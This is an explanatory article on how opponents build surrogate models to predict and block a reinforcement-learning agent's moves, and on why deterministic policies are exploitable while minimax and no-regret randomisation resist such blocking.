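# How opponents that predict an agent's next action can block its movement

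## What it means to predict and block an agent

Predicting and blocking is a way of defeating an autonomous agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by learning what it usually does and then getting in its way. For example, an agent might have to cross a ten-by-ten grid to reach a goal, moving up, down, left or right. An opponent watches a few dozen crossings and records the agent's situation and move at each step. It then fits a model to this record to predict the agent's next move. When the agent next reaches a square from which it has always gone right, the opponent places an obstacle on the square to the right. The agent then has to take a detour, which the opponent also records.

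*SARL*, a 2026 workshop paper by Shymanski and Sen, reports experiments on an arrangement of this kind. The same weakness can occur outside grids. *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)* (Shymanski, Nivison and Sen, 2026) gives the example of a cyber-defence agent that always responds to a given threat in the same way, so an attacker who has learned the response can plan around it.

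### States, actions and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which an agent learns from trial and error. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) sets out the standard model. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a numerical reward. In the grid, the state includes the agent's position, the goal and any obstacles. The reward might be 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

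A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Under a deterministic policy, the agent always takes the same action in a given state. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability, and the agent picks an action at random according to those probabilities. From the same square, it might go right 70% of the time and up 30% of the time.

The agent tries to collect a high return, the sum of its rewards over the episode. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1. The Q-value of an action a in a state s, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes a in s and then follows its policy. Suppose the goal is two squares right and one square up, nothing is in the way, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent plays as well as possible after its first move. If it first goes right,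 it gets the reward of 1 on the third move, after two steps of delay, so the Q-value of going right is 0.9², or 0.81. If it first goes left, it has to move back, which delays the reward until the fifth move and lowers the Q-value to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value is acting greedily.

The agent has to learn these values. In Q-learning, a classic method, it starts with a table of zeros. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action it took part of the way towards a new estimate, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The agent that crosses the grid in both 2026 studies is a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network instead of a table.

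### Why trained agents tend to be deterministic

When only one agent acts, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because choosing at random can at best match the expected return of the best action. The expected return of a random choice is the average of the actions' Q-values, weighted by their probabilities, and an average cannot be larger than the largest value in it.

In the example above, going up is also worth 0.81, the same as going right. Albrecht and colleagues point out that an optimal policy may split its choice among equally good actions in any proportion, so the agent could choose randomly between right and up without doing any worse. However, ordinary training gives it no reason to do so. A neural network's estimates for the two moves will almost never be exactly equal, and a greedy agent always takes the move with the higher estimate.

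Agents behave randomly while they learn because they have to try actions to find out how good they are. They usually do this through epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest, called the greedy action. With four actions and ε at 0.2, the agent takes the greedy action 85 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent. Practitioners normally turn this randomness off after training. Shymanski and Sen start their agents at ε = 1, which is fully random, let ε decay over training, and set it to zero for the evaluation, so their blocker faces an agent that always takes the same action in a given state.

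Policy-gradient methods, another large family, directly adjust the probabilities of a stochastic policy, but here too engineers often remove the randomness before deployment, which makes the agent easier to predict. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as common practice to learn a stochastic policy and then deploy its deterministic version, because random controllers typically fall short of the reliability, safety and traceability standards of fields such as autonomous driving and industrial plants. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to tasks with safety or cost constraints, proving that, under certain technical assumptions, training with noise and then switching it off still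 leads to the best deterministic policy.

All of this is sound advice for an agent that works alone. But the argument for determinism holds only if the environment responds to a given action in a given state in the same way, however often the agent has taken that action before. A blocker with a fixed habit meets this condition. If it always closes the same square, the agent can treat it as part of the terrain, and some deterministic detour is optimal. An adaptive blocker, which keeps refitting its model while it plays, breaks the condition because going right for the fiftieth time is less likely to succeed than going right for the first.

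### Playing against an opponent

In this second case, the grid becomes a zero-sum game if the agent scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing, and the blocker scores the reverse. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists call a policy a strategy. A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. A best response is the strategy that does best against a particular fixed opponent. The minimax value is the highest average score a player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does.

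In rock-paper-scissors, where the winner of each round takes one point from the loser, the minimax value is 0, and a player can guarantee it only by playing each move with probability one third. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best response is paper, which wins every round. Paper is also the best response to an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. It then wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points per round.

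Albrecht and colleagues note that in a minimax solution, neither player gains from learning the other's policy in advance. This matters for blocking because an opponent can know the exact probability of each move and still not know which one comes next. But anyone who knows a player's deterministic policy also knows its next move. In the textbook's account of Michael Littman's 1994 grid soccer, the deterministic player lost every game to an opponent trained specifically against it.

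### Modelability

An opponent seldom gets the policy announced to it and has to build a surrogate, a model that it fits to the agent's observed behaviour in order to predict the agent's actions. Shymanski and Sen define the modelability of a policy as the expected agreement between the surrogate's prediction and the agent's choice, over the states the agent visits:

M(π, g) = E[ 1{g(s) = π(s)} ], for states s that occur when the agent follows π

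Here π is the policy, g is the surrogate, and the curly bracket equals 1 when the two agree and 0 when they differ. Suppose an agent spends 60 percent of its steps in open space, where the surrogate is right 90 percent of the time, and 40 percent near obstacles, where it is right 50 percent of the time. Modelability is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74. What the agent would do in places it never visits does not affect the result. Surrogate accuracy is the measured version of modelability, the share of the agent's recorded actions that the surrogate predicts correctly.

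A policy's modelability depends on the surrogate used to predict it, because the surrogate appears in the formula. In Shymanski and Sen's main experiments, the surrogate is a decision tree that applies at most four yes-or-no tests to a state, such as whether the goal is to the right or the way up is blocked, before making a prediction. The tree can therefore have at most 16 endings. It may fail to predict a deterministic policy that depends on many features at once, though a deeper tree may predict the same policy well. When Shymanski and Sen compared trees of depth 2, 4 and 8, the shallow ones predicted poorly, which benefited agents trained to be hard to model.

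The observer's data matter as much as its model. A tree trained on three crossings has little basis for predicting moves on most of the board. Successful blocking can also make the data less useful, because an obstacle pushes the agent onto squares it rarely used before, where the surrogate has few examples.

Randomness in an agent's policy limits how accurately an opponent can predict its actions. If the agent takes its most likely action in some state 85 percent of the time, the best possible surrogate is right 85 percent of the time in that state. For a deterministic policy, the limit is 100 percent, provided the surrogate has access to all the policy's inputs. How close a real observer gets to this limit depends on its model and its data.

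### Two meanings of "exploitability"

Papers use this word for two different quantities, and readers can easily mistake one for the other.

In game theory, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes exploitability as a policy's performance against its worst-case opponent. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average return of a worst-case opponent that plays each side of the game half the time, so no opponent can do better than tie, on average, against a policy with zero exploitability. The paper also notes that some value-based algorithms, the family that includes Q-learning, can express only deterministic policies, which are maximally exploitable in rock-paper-scissors. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*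 (2019) defines exploitability slightly differently, as the amount the other player could gain by switching from its current strategy to a best response. Against constant rock, an opponent who currently plays scissors would go from −1 to 1, a gain of 2 points a round, although constant rock's worst-case score is only 1 point below the minimax value.

Shymanski and Sen use the word in a more practical sense, for how much their adaptive blocker reduces task success compared with no intervention. They say this differs from the game-theoretic notion.

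The practical and game-theoretic measures can differ widely. Suppose an agent reaches its goal in 95 percent of episodes when left alone, 40 percent against the blocker in the experiment, and 25 percent against the worst possible blocker. The best that any policy could guarantee with a blocker present is 60 percent. The agent has lost 55 points in the practical sense (95 minus 40) and falls 35 points short in the game-theoretic sense (60 minus 25). A perfect minimax agent that also reached its goal in 95 percent of episodes when left alone would still lose 35 points against the worst blocker, because obstacles make the goal harder to reach, but its game-theoretic shortfall would be zero. An agent can also look safe only because the blocker in the test predicted its actions poorly.

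From here on, exploitability means how far a policy's result against its worst-case opponent falls short of the minimax value. The loss from blocking means how much lower an agent's success rate is with a blocker than without one.

### The attack in four steps

With these terms the attack on the grid agent comes down to a loop.

1. Observe. The blocker records pairs of states and actions as the agent moves. Shymanski and Sen's blocker works from the latest 500 steps.
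2. Fit. It trains a surrogate on the record, with the agent's own actions as the right answers. In their evaluation this happens again every ten episodes.
3. Predict. Before each move, it feeds the current state to the surrogate and gets back a guess at the next action.
4. Obstruct. It tries to place an obstacle in the predicted direction, if the rules allow one there.

Besides placing an obstacle, a pursuer can wait at the agent's destination, and an adversary with enough control can remove the action altogether. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied an adversary that deletes options from the agent's list of legal actions before the agent chooses. This adversary doesn't use a surrogate, but learns by trial and error which deletions lower the agent's score.

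How much harm a blocker can do depends heavily on what information it has. The four-step attack needs at least some record of past behaviour to fit a model to. At the other extreme, a blocker that has the parameters of a deterministic policy can run its own copy on the current state and get the exact next move. If the policy is stochastic, the copy gives only the probabilities. The attacker in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is between these extremes. It sees everything the victim observes but has no access to the victim's architecture, parameters or gradients, and it can interfere only through its own moves.

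Kujur tested how much seeing a victim's private information helps an adversary in Leduc poker, a game with a six-card deck. With random deletions, the victim averaged −0.98 per hand. The average fell to −2.30 against an adversary that could see the victim's private card, and to −1.71 against one that could see only the betting and the public card. The margins of error of the last two results overlap, so it is uncertain how much seeing the private card helped, but public information was clearly enough for the adversary to do better than random deletions.

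Shymanski and Sen do not give their blocker the goal's location, because a blocker that could see the goal could trivially obstruct it. However, their surrogate predicts the agent's next action from the agent's own observation, a list of 13 numbers that includes the distance to the goal along each axis. The blocker cannot wall off the goal directly, but its predictions still depend partly on the goal's direction. The opponent in the earlier grid study by Shymanski and colleagues had less information. It placed obstacles at random at first, then used the agent's recent history and most common directions.

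## Why a blocker beats a predictable mover

Being predictable lowers an agent's score even in a game that lasts one step. Suppose an agent can choose move A, worth a points, or move B, worth b points, where a ≥ b > 0. At the same moment, a blocker closes one of the two ways, and the agent scores 0 if it chose that way. The game is zero-sum, so the blocker tries to minimize the agent's average score.

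| | Blocker closes A | Blocker closes B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes A | 0 | a |
| Agent takes B | b | 0 |

An agent that always takes A gets 0 against any blocker that knows this, even if A is worth a hundred times as much as B. An agent that always takes B also gets 0 against a blocker that knows its choice, so no fixed choice can guarantee more than 0.

### The best mixture

Now let the agent take A with probability p and B otherwise. If the blocker closes A, the agent scores only when it takes B, and its average is b(1 − p). If the blocker closes B, the average is ap. The agent can count on only the smaller of these two numbers. Raising p makes ap larger and b(1 − p) smaller, so the smaller number is as large as possible when the two are equal:

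ap = b(1 − p), which gives p = b/(a + b)

Putting this p back into either side gives the minimax value of the game, ab/(a + b).

With a = 3 and b = 1, the agent takes A, the better move, only a quarter of the time and secures 0.75 points on average. It has to take A rarely enough that the blocker gains nothing by concentrating on it. If the agent took A three quarters of the time, the blocker would always close A and the agent would average 0.25 points. With an even split, the agent would average 0.5.

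The same calculation works for the blocker. If it closes A with probability r, the agent averages 3(1 − r) by taking A and r by taking B. These are equal at r = 3/4, where both are worth 0.75. So the blocker closes the better move three quarters of the time, which makes the lesser move worth taking. In general, the blocker closes A with probability a/(a + b).

The example also shows that surrogate accuracy can mislead, because an agent can be fairly easy to predict and still have zero exploitability. A surrogate that always predicts B is right 75 percent of the time against this agent. But a blocker that acts on that prediction and always closes B concedes 0.75 points on average, the same as if it always closed A.

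*Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) opens with a betting game with the same structure. One player hides either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and the other picks a hand and keeps its contents. An empty hand corresponds to a closed way, with a = 2 and b = 1. The chooser should pick the right hand a third of the time, which wins an average of two thirds of a coin.

Being predictable hurts the agent only when a correct guess lets the blocker make the agent's move worth less than the alternative. Otherwise, the agent does not need to mix. Suppose the obstacle on A only slows the agent down, so that A is still worth 2 when closed, while B is worth 1 when open and 0 when closed. The agent should then always take A, even if the blocker knows it will, because A gives at least 2 and B gives at most 1. Karlin and Peres use a game with these payoffs to illustrate a saddle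 point, a pair of fixed choices that neither player has a reason to change.

### The minimax theorem

In the game with a = 3 and b = 1, the agent can guarantee itself 0.75 and the blocker can guarantee to concede no more than 0.75. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet in this way. Every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices has a value V. One player has a mixed strategy that wins at least V on average, whatever the opponent does, and the other has a mixed strategy that loses at most V on average. In symbols, if x and y are the players' probabilities and u(x, y) is the first player's average score:

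max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = V = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

Endriss (2024), in *Zero-Sum Games*, interprets the left side as what a player can achieve by moving first and the right side as what the same player can achieve by moving second. Without randomness, the order matters. If the agent must announce its move first, the blocker closes that route and the agent gets 0. If the blocker must announce first, the agent takes the open route and gets at least 1. When the players announce only their probabilities, the agent gets 0.75 on average, whoever announces first.

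The theorem concerns averages, so the agent may still run into the obstacle in any single round. When both sides play optimally, this happens with probability 3/8.

### A crossing of many steps

Suppose an agent has to go up and right across open ground, so both moves are equally good. The blocker predicts each move with accuracy q and blocks the predicted direction. The agent then advances with probability 1 − q, so each advance takes 1/(1 − q) steps on average. A trip between opposite corners of a ten-by-ten grid needs 18 forward moves, so it takes 18/(1 − q) steps on average.

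| Prediction accuracy q | Average steps for 18 forward moves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 180 |

If an agent chooses between the two moves by tossing a fair coin that the blocker cannot see, no blocker can raise q above 0.5, so the average trip at most doubles in length. Against a deterministic agent, q can reach 1, and the agent then never arrives.

The same gain in the blocker's accuracy delays the agent more when accuracy is already high. Going from 80 to 90 percent doubles the average trip length because the blocker makes half as many mistakes. The difference is larger under a time limit. With 100 steps, the limit in Shymanski and Sen's grid, the agent completes the 18 moves about 73 percent of the time at q = 0.8 and about 1 percent of the time at q = 0.9.

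These figures come from a toy model with strong assumptions. The blocker acts at every step, and its obstacle disappears before the next one. A failed move wastes only one step. Both forward moves are available everywhere, although on a real grid an agent at the top edge can only go right. The model also assumes that prediction errors are independent and equally likely at every step. For a deterministic agent, this last assumption understates the blocker's effect. If the surrogate correctly predicts the agent's move on some square, the agent bumps into the obstacle, stays where it is and, if nothing else in its observation has changed, tries the same move again. The surrogate then predicts correctly again, and the agent is stuck permanently. A surrogate that is right on 80 percent of the squares could stop such an agent within a few moves.

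### Littman's grid soccer

Littman brought this reasoning into reinforcement learning in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994). The idea came from a video game called sumo. Littman recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that Q-learning could not produce a good strategy for sumo, because a player needs some random behaviour to fake out the opponent. A Markov game extends the standard one-agent model by giving a second player its own actions, so the next state and the reward depend on what both players do. Littman later learned that mathematicians already knew the model as a stochastic game and had proved results about it in 1953, before anyone had defined the one-agent version.

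The test game is a small version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. Two players each choose one of five actions (north, south, east, west or stand), and the game then carries out both actions in random order. A player scores a point by carrying the ball into the correct goal. Both players then return to their starting squares, and one of them gets the ball at random. If a player tries to enter the other's square, the move fails and the player standing there gets the ball. A good way to defend is therefore to block the attacker by standing where it will try to go.

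Littman describes one position in which a clever defender could indefinitely block an attacker that always takes the same action. The attacker can guarantee itself an opening only by choosing at random between standing still and going south, because the defender then cannot predict which it will do.

#### Minimax-Q

Ordinary Q-learning cannot find such a policy, because it leads the agent to always choose the action with the highest learned value. In the one-step game with a = 3 and b = 1, an agent trained against a blocker that closes each way half the time would learn that A is worth 1.5 and B is worth 0.5. It would then take A every time, and a blocker that knew this would always close A, leaving the agent with 0.

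Littman's minimax-Q algorithm stores a number Q(s, a, o) for every combination of state s, the agent's action a and the opponent's action o. In the one-step game, it would learn all four entries of the payoff table separately.

1. It moves the entry for the actions just taken towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and V(s′) is the current estimate of the next state's value.
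2. It treats the entries for the current state as a payoff table and looks for the probabilities with the best worst-case average.
3. It stores these probabilities as its policy in that state, and their worst-case average as the state's value.

The second step is a linear program, a problem of maximising a quantity subject to linear constraints. In the one-step game, the quantity is v and the constraints are 3p ≥ v and 1 − p ≥ v, where p is a probability. The maximum is v = 0.75 at p = 1/4, as before. Solving a linear program at every learning step takes a lot of computation, and Littman suggested that approximate solutions might be enough.

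Because the entries include the value of the next state, the method also covers cases where a failed move only delays the agent. Suppose an agent that collides with the obstacle stays put and faces the same choice again, with a discount factor of 0.9. A collision is then worth 0.9v instead of 0, where v is the value of the repeated choice. Solving for v gives about 0.995, up from 0.75. The agent now takes A about 5 percent of the time, and the blocker guards A about 95 percent of the time. An agent that always takes A still gets nothing, because the blocker guards A at every step.

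#### The challenger test

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with Q-learning and two with minimax-Q. Within each pair, one policy learned against a random opponent and the other against a second learner of the same kind. Littman then froze the policies and tested them against the random opponent and a hand-written deterministic player with simple rules for scoring and blocking. Finally, each policy faced a new Q-learning agent trained specifically to beat it. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

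| Policy | Against random play | Against the hand-written player | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, trained against another Q-learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against another minimax-Q learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |

Neither Q-learning policy ever scored against its challenger. Littman attributes this largely to determinism, since every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. Results against other opponents did not predict this failure. The policy that did best against the hand-written player won 76.3 percent of those games but none against its challenger. Littman found that it had learned, by luck, a perfect defence against the hand-written player.

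The challengers did not have to randomise, because some deterministic policy is always a best response to a frozen opponent. Q-learning is a suitable way to look for such a policy. A challenger found this way would probably be just as helpless against a new challenger trained to beat it.

Neither side has an advantage in this game, so an optimal policy would win about half the completed games against even the strongest challenger. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0 and 37.5 percent, probably because they had not finished learning. An optimal minimax-Q policy should not depend on the opponent it trained against, yet the two policies differed both here and against the hand-written player. Littman suggests that a strong training opponent leads the learner into important parts of the game that a random opponent seldom reaches. The retrospective adds that an uncooperative opponent can keep minimax-Q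 in a small fraction of the possible positions, so it may play very badly in the others.

In 1994 Littman could not prove that minimax-Q converges, but he and Csaba Szepesvári later worked out conditions under which it does. Even so, convergence in the limit does not show how good a policy is after a million steps. Littman calls the better of the two policies beatable "but only barely so", but that understates its weakness, since it lost five games for every three it won. The challengers were learners of limited skill, and a stronger one might have won more often. The experiment is good evidence that a deterministic attack can fail completely in a game of this kind, but weaker evidence of how safe a learned stochastic policy is.

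### When the agent can see the block

Everything so far assumes that neither player knows the other's current choice when making its own. The choices do not have to be simultaneous. A blocker could dig a pit an hour in advance, and the game would be the same as long as the agent couldn't see the pit.

If the agent sees the obstacle before it moves, it can follow a deterministic rule of taking A if A is open and B otherwise. With a = 3 and b = 1, the blocker's best reply is to close A, and the agent gets 1, which is more than the 0.75 it could secure by randomizing in the hidden game. The agent loses nothing by revealing its rule, because even a blocker that predicts it perfectly has to leave one route open. The agent still gets 2 points less than it would with both routes open, but none of that loss comes from being predictable.

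Chess, backgammon and tic-tac-toe do not require random play. Littman notes that games with alternating turns always have an optimal deterministic policy, and that the need for randomness comes from a player's uncertainty about the opponent's current move. Such games also don't need the linear program, because the learner only has to take the best action against the opponent's best reply. A chess player with a fixed, faulty habit can still lose to someone who has studied it, but the cause is the bad moves, which a better deterministic player would avoid.

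At the other extreme, the blocker sees the agent's actual move before choosing its own. The agent then gets 0 whatever it does, and randomising does not help, because the blocker acts after the random choice is made. An accurate surrogate gives a blocker much the same advantage over a deterministic agent, even if the two formally act at the same time.

The order of events therefore matters when interpreting experiments. In Shymanski and Sen's grid, the agent observes whether each of the four directions is blocked, but their description leaves unclear whether it observes a new obstacle before it moves. If it does, a well-trained greedy agent could step around the obstacle, and its losses would come mainly from the shape of the walls that build up. If it does not, the agent also loses moves by trying to enter cells it doesn't know are blocked, as in the one-step game. Randomising would help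 much more in this second case.

### Walls that stay and dead ends

In the toy model of the crossing, obstacles vanish after each step. Shymanski and Sen's snapshot of their grid shows several obstacles at once, so theirs evidently last longer.

Lasting walls help the agent in one way, because a particular obstacle can surprise it only once.

But walls also accumulate. Suppose the agent stands on a square with four open sides and cannot see a new wall until it hits it. A blocker that predicts every move closes one side per step and seals the agent in after four steps. If the agent instead picks at random among the open sides, the blocker has a one-in-four chance of guessing the first move. If it keeps guessing right, its chances rise to one in three, then one in two, and the last move is certain. The blocker therefore traps the agent on that square once in 24 times, or about 4 percent of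 the time. The random agent runs a similar risk on later squares, and many of its moves lead away from the goal.

If the agent sees each new wall before it moves, a blocker that places only one wall per step cannot trap it this way. As long as at least two sides are open before the wall is placed, the agent can leave through one that remains open.

Wrong predictions can also hinder the agent if obstacles stay in place rather than vanish, because a misplaced wall can narrow a route that the agent needs ten moves later. A blocker with mediocre surrogate accuracy can therefore still significantly hinder the agent over an episode.

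Prediction hardly matters in a dead end or a one-square-wide corridor. The agent has only one useful move, so b = 0 and ab/(a + b) is also 0. The blocker doesn't need a surrogate to know where to put the obstacle, and choosing randomly between the exit and a wall doesn't help the agent. Seeing the obstacle first doesn't help either if it fills the only exit. The agent has to protect itself earlier, by hiding its choice of route or avoiding places with a single exit.

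### Agents that keep learning

An obvious objection to Littman's test is that the policies were frozen. An agent that noticed A failing repeatedly could switch to B. In a retrospective, Littman reports that later researchers asked why the agent should not keep learning, and whether it would still need a stochastic policy if it did. Littman replies that a learning algorithm ought to be able to produce a good policy that no longer learns, as is standard elsewhere in machine learning. Littman had also warned in the 1994 paper that an opponent could lead an adaptive agent to learn a poor policy and then exploit it.

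A result from online learning, the study of repeated decisions made without knowing what comes next, gives a more general answer. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of several options. An adversary decides which options fail, and the learner then sees how each option would have done. The learner's regret is its number of failures minus the number the best single option would have had over the same rounds. The learner does well if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

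A deterministic learner cannot achieve this against an adversary that knows its algorithm. However the learner adapts, its algorithm and the history so far determine its next choice. The adversary can therefore run a copy of the algorithm on the same history, predict the choice, and make only that option fail. The learner fails in all T rounds. With two options, exactly one fails each round, so the better one fails in at most T/2 rounds and the regret is at least T/2. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls this Cover's impossibility result. With four options, as in a grid, the best fixed direction would have failed in at most a quarter of the rounds.

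The agent moves right until it is blocked, then moves up, and the opponent blocks it there too. Switching directions does not help if the opponent can predict when the agent will switch.

Randomising changes the result. Hedge, a standard method described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), gives every option a weight. After each round it reduces the weights of the options that failed, then picks its next option at random in proportion to the weights. The adversary may know the exact weights, but it has to decide which options fail before it knows which one the learner has picked.

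*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a bound for an efficient randomised algorithm. If there are N options and the best of them fails L times, the expected number of failures is at most

(1 + ε)L + (log N)/ε

where ε is a small number that controls how sharply the weights change. Take two options and an adversary that makes each fail half the time. Over 100 rounds the best option fails 50 times, and with a well-chosen ε the bound is about 62 failures. Over 10,000 rounds it is about 5,118, against 10,000 for any deterministic learner facing the simulating adversary. The regret per round has fallen from 0.12 to 0.012.

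No deterministic algorithm can match the best randomised one. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) gives the best possible bounds for a broad class of prediction problems. When the best available predictor makes k mistakes and k is large, the optimal deterministic learner makes about 2k mistakes in the worst case, and the optimal randomised learner makes about k.

An agent with low regret earns close to the minimax value or more against a blocker. This holds even though regret compares the agent with one that always makes the same move against the same obstacles, when the blocker would in fact have moved the obstacles to stop it. In the one-step game with a = 3 and b = 1, suppose the blocker has closed A in a share r of the rounds and B in the rest. Always taking A would have earned 3(1 − r) points per round, and always taking B would have earned r. The larger of these is at least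 0.75 for any r, so an agent whose regret per round is close to zero earns close to 0.75 or more, without having solved the game in advance. Against a blocker that closes each way equally often, it earns close to 1.5, because it learns to favour A.

As in the one-step game, the guarantee depends on keeping the agent's current random draw hidden from the opponent. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* distinguishes adversaries that know only the learner's past choices from those that also know its current random draw.

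*Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (2021) explains that knowing an algorithm's random draws doesn't help an adversary if the algorithm is deterministic, because it makes none, but the guarantees of algorithms that rely on randomness may fail. *Online Learning* (2019) describes the extreme case, where the adversary waits for the learner to pick an option and then makes that option fail. With two options, the regret can again reach T/2, however the learner chooses. If an opponent can reproduce the output of an agent's random number generator, the agent is as predictable as a deterministic one.

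The simulating adversary needs the learner's exact algorithm and everything the learner has observed. A blocker that has only a record of past moves must rely on a surrogate model of the agent, so the same attack works only to the extent that the surrogate reproduces the agent's choices.

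## How an opponent learns to predict an agent's next action

A surrogate is usually a supervised learning model, trained on examples labeled with the agent's own move. The blocker can collect these examples without knowing the agent's reward or how the agent was trained.

### Recording the agent's behaviour

In the easiest case, the observer sees both the agent's states and its actions. It records entries such as "square (3, 4), goal to the right, way up blocked, went right".

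The observer often sees only an agent's movements and has to infer its actions from them. On a grid this is mostly simple, since an agent that moved from (3, 4) to (4, 4) must have gone right. But an agent that stayed in place may have bumped into any of the obstacles around it. A successful blocker causes many such steps. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes a solution from simulated robot soccer, where players see the ball and each other move but not the commands behind the movements. One classifier learns to infer a player's action from two consecutive states of the field. Another predicts the player's next action from the current state and the inferred action. Any mistakes the first classifier makes end up in the data for the second.

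The observer must also choose which features of the situation to record. If the agent's choice depends on a feature missing from the record, such as its battery level, a deterministic agent will look random. For example, it might go right on seven visits to a square and up on the other three, even though the recorded features were the same each time. If the observer records every feature, there may be too many situations to observe. With n features that can each take m values, there are up to mⁿ situations. Thirteen features with three values each give up to about 1.6 million, and the observer will never see most of them.

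### Fitting the surrogate

Before fitting the surrogate, a careful observer sets aside whole episodes for testing. Neighbouring steps of one crossing are almost identical, so if the observer assigns single steps at random, the test will contain situations that the surrogate has practically seen already. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), which trains a language model to predict opponents in repeated games, divides its 12,000 recorded decisions by complete matches for training, validation and testing.

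The simplest surrogate counts the moves the agent has made from each square. Suppose the agent has gone right six times and up twice from a certain square. The observer adds one imaginary observation for each of the four directions, so that it never rules out a move it has not seen yet. It then predicts right with probability 7/12, up with 3/12, and left and down with 1/12 each. Statisticians call this updating a Dirichlet distribution. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains that the estimate approaches the true probabilities as observations accumulate, provided that the agent's strategy stays fixed and the observer can see everything the agent's choice depends on. Hidden information, such as a private hand of cards, makes the task much harder, and the paper finds that in some small games existing methods fail to accurately model even a player whose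 strategy never changes.

Counting gives no prediction for a square the agent has never visited, so most surrogates generalise from one situation to another:

- A decision tree, such as Shymanski and Sen's, suits agents that choose deterministically, according to Albrecht and Stone, who add that efficient methods exist for learning one.
- A neural network takes the features as input and gives a probability for each action. Training a network to copy recorded actions is called behavioural cloning.
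- A sequence model reads the last several states and actions instead of only the current one. It can therefore predict an agent that remembers where it has been.

Behavioural cloning usually adjusts the surrogate network to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log g(a | s) over the record. The term g(a | s) is the probability that the surrogate gave to the action a that the agent took in state s. If that probability was 0.9, the step adds 0.11 to the sum being averaged. If it was only 0.1, the step adds 2.30, so the loss rises steeply when the surrogate gives a low probability to the action the agent took.

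The predictor may output a single action or a probability for each possible action. Probabilities are more useful to a blocker because they show whether the agent will almost certainly go right from a given square or is only slightly more likely to go right than up.

### Keeping it up to date

A surrogate becomes less accurate when the agent changes its behavior, and being blocked gives the agent a reason to change. The blocker can refit the surrogate on a sliding window of recent steps, as Shymanski and Sen's blocker does with the latest 500. If the agent switches abruptly to a new route, half of this window still describes the old route after 250 steps, or about 14 crossings of 18 moves each. With a shorter window, the surrogate adapts sooner but has less data to learn from.

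Another remedy is to give older observations less weight. Albrecht and Stone describe a poker program that multiplies the weight of past observations by a decay factor. With a factor of 0.9 per new observation, an old one has less than half its original weight after seven more.

*Strategic Communication under Threat* (La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues, 2026) studies a pursuer that usually cannot see the evader it is chasing. The pursuer can ask for the evader's position, but this reveals its own, and the evader may shoot it. Between requests, a model predicts where the evader is from its last known position and the time since then. Each answer supplies the true position, which corrects the model. The model trains alongside the pursuer and the evader because both learn throughout, and a fixed model would keep predicting the evader's old behavior.

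### Recognising a known type

Predicting actions from scratch can take many observations. Albrecht and Stone's survey groups the methods into seven families, three of which matter most for blocking. In policy reconstruction, described above, the opponent estimates what the agent will do in each situation. In type-based reasoning, the opponent assumes that the agent behaves in one of several known ways and works out which one. In plan recognition, the opponent infers what the agent is trying to achieve. A more recent survey, *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026), also covers all three, including policies reconstructed from action frequencies.

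A type is a complete description of how an agent behaves. Suppose a blocker knows two types of grid agent. When both moves are open, type A goes right 90 percent of the time and type B goes right 30 percent of the time; otherwise they go up. The blocker initially considers the types equally likely. After each move, it multiplies its belief in each type by the probability of that move under that type, then rescales the beliefs to add up to 1. If the agent goes right three times, the probabilities multiply to 0.9³ = 0.729 for type A and 0.3³ = 0.027 for type B, so the blocker is 96 percent sure of type A.

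The blocker learns to predict the agent this quickly only if the agent's type is on its list. Suppose the agent is of neither type and goes right 60 percent of the time. After 60 moves right and 40 up, the blocker will favour type B by about 150,000 to 1. It will then predict up every time, although the agent goes right more often. The blocker can't detect this error from its beliefs, because they only compare the types with each other.

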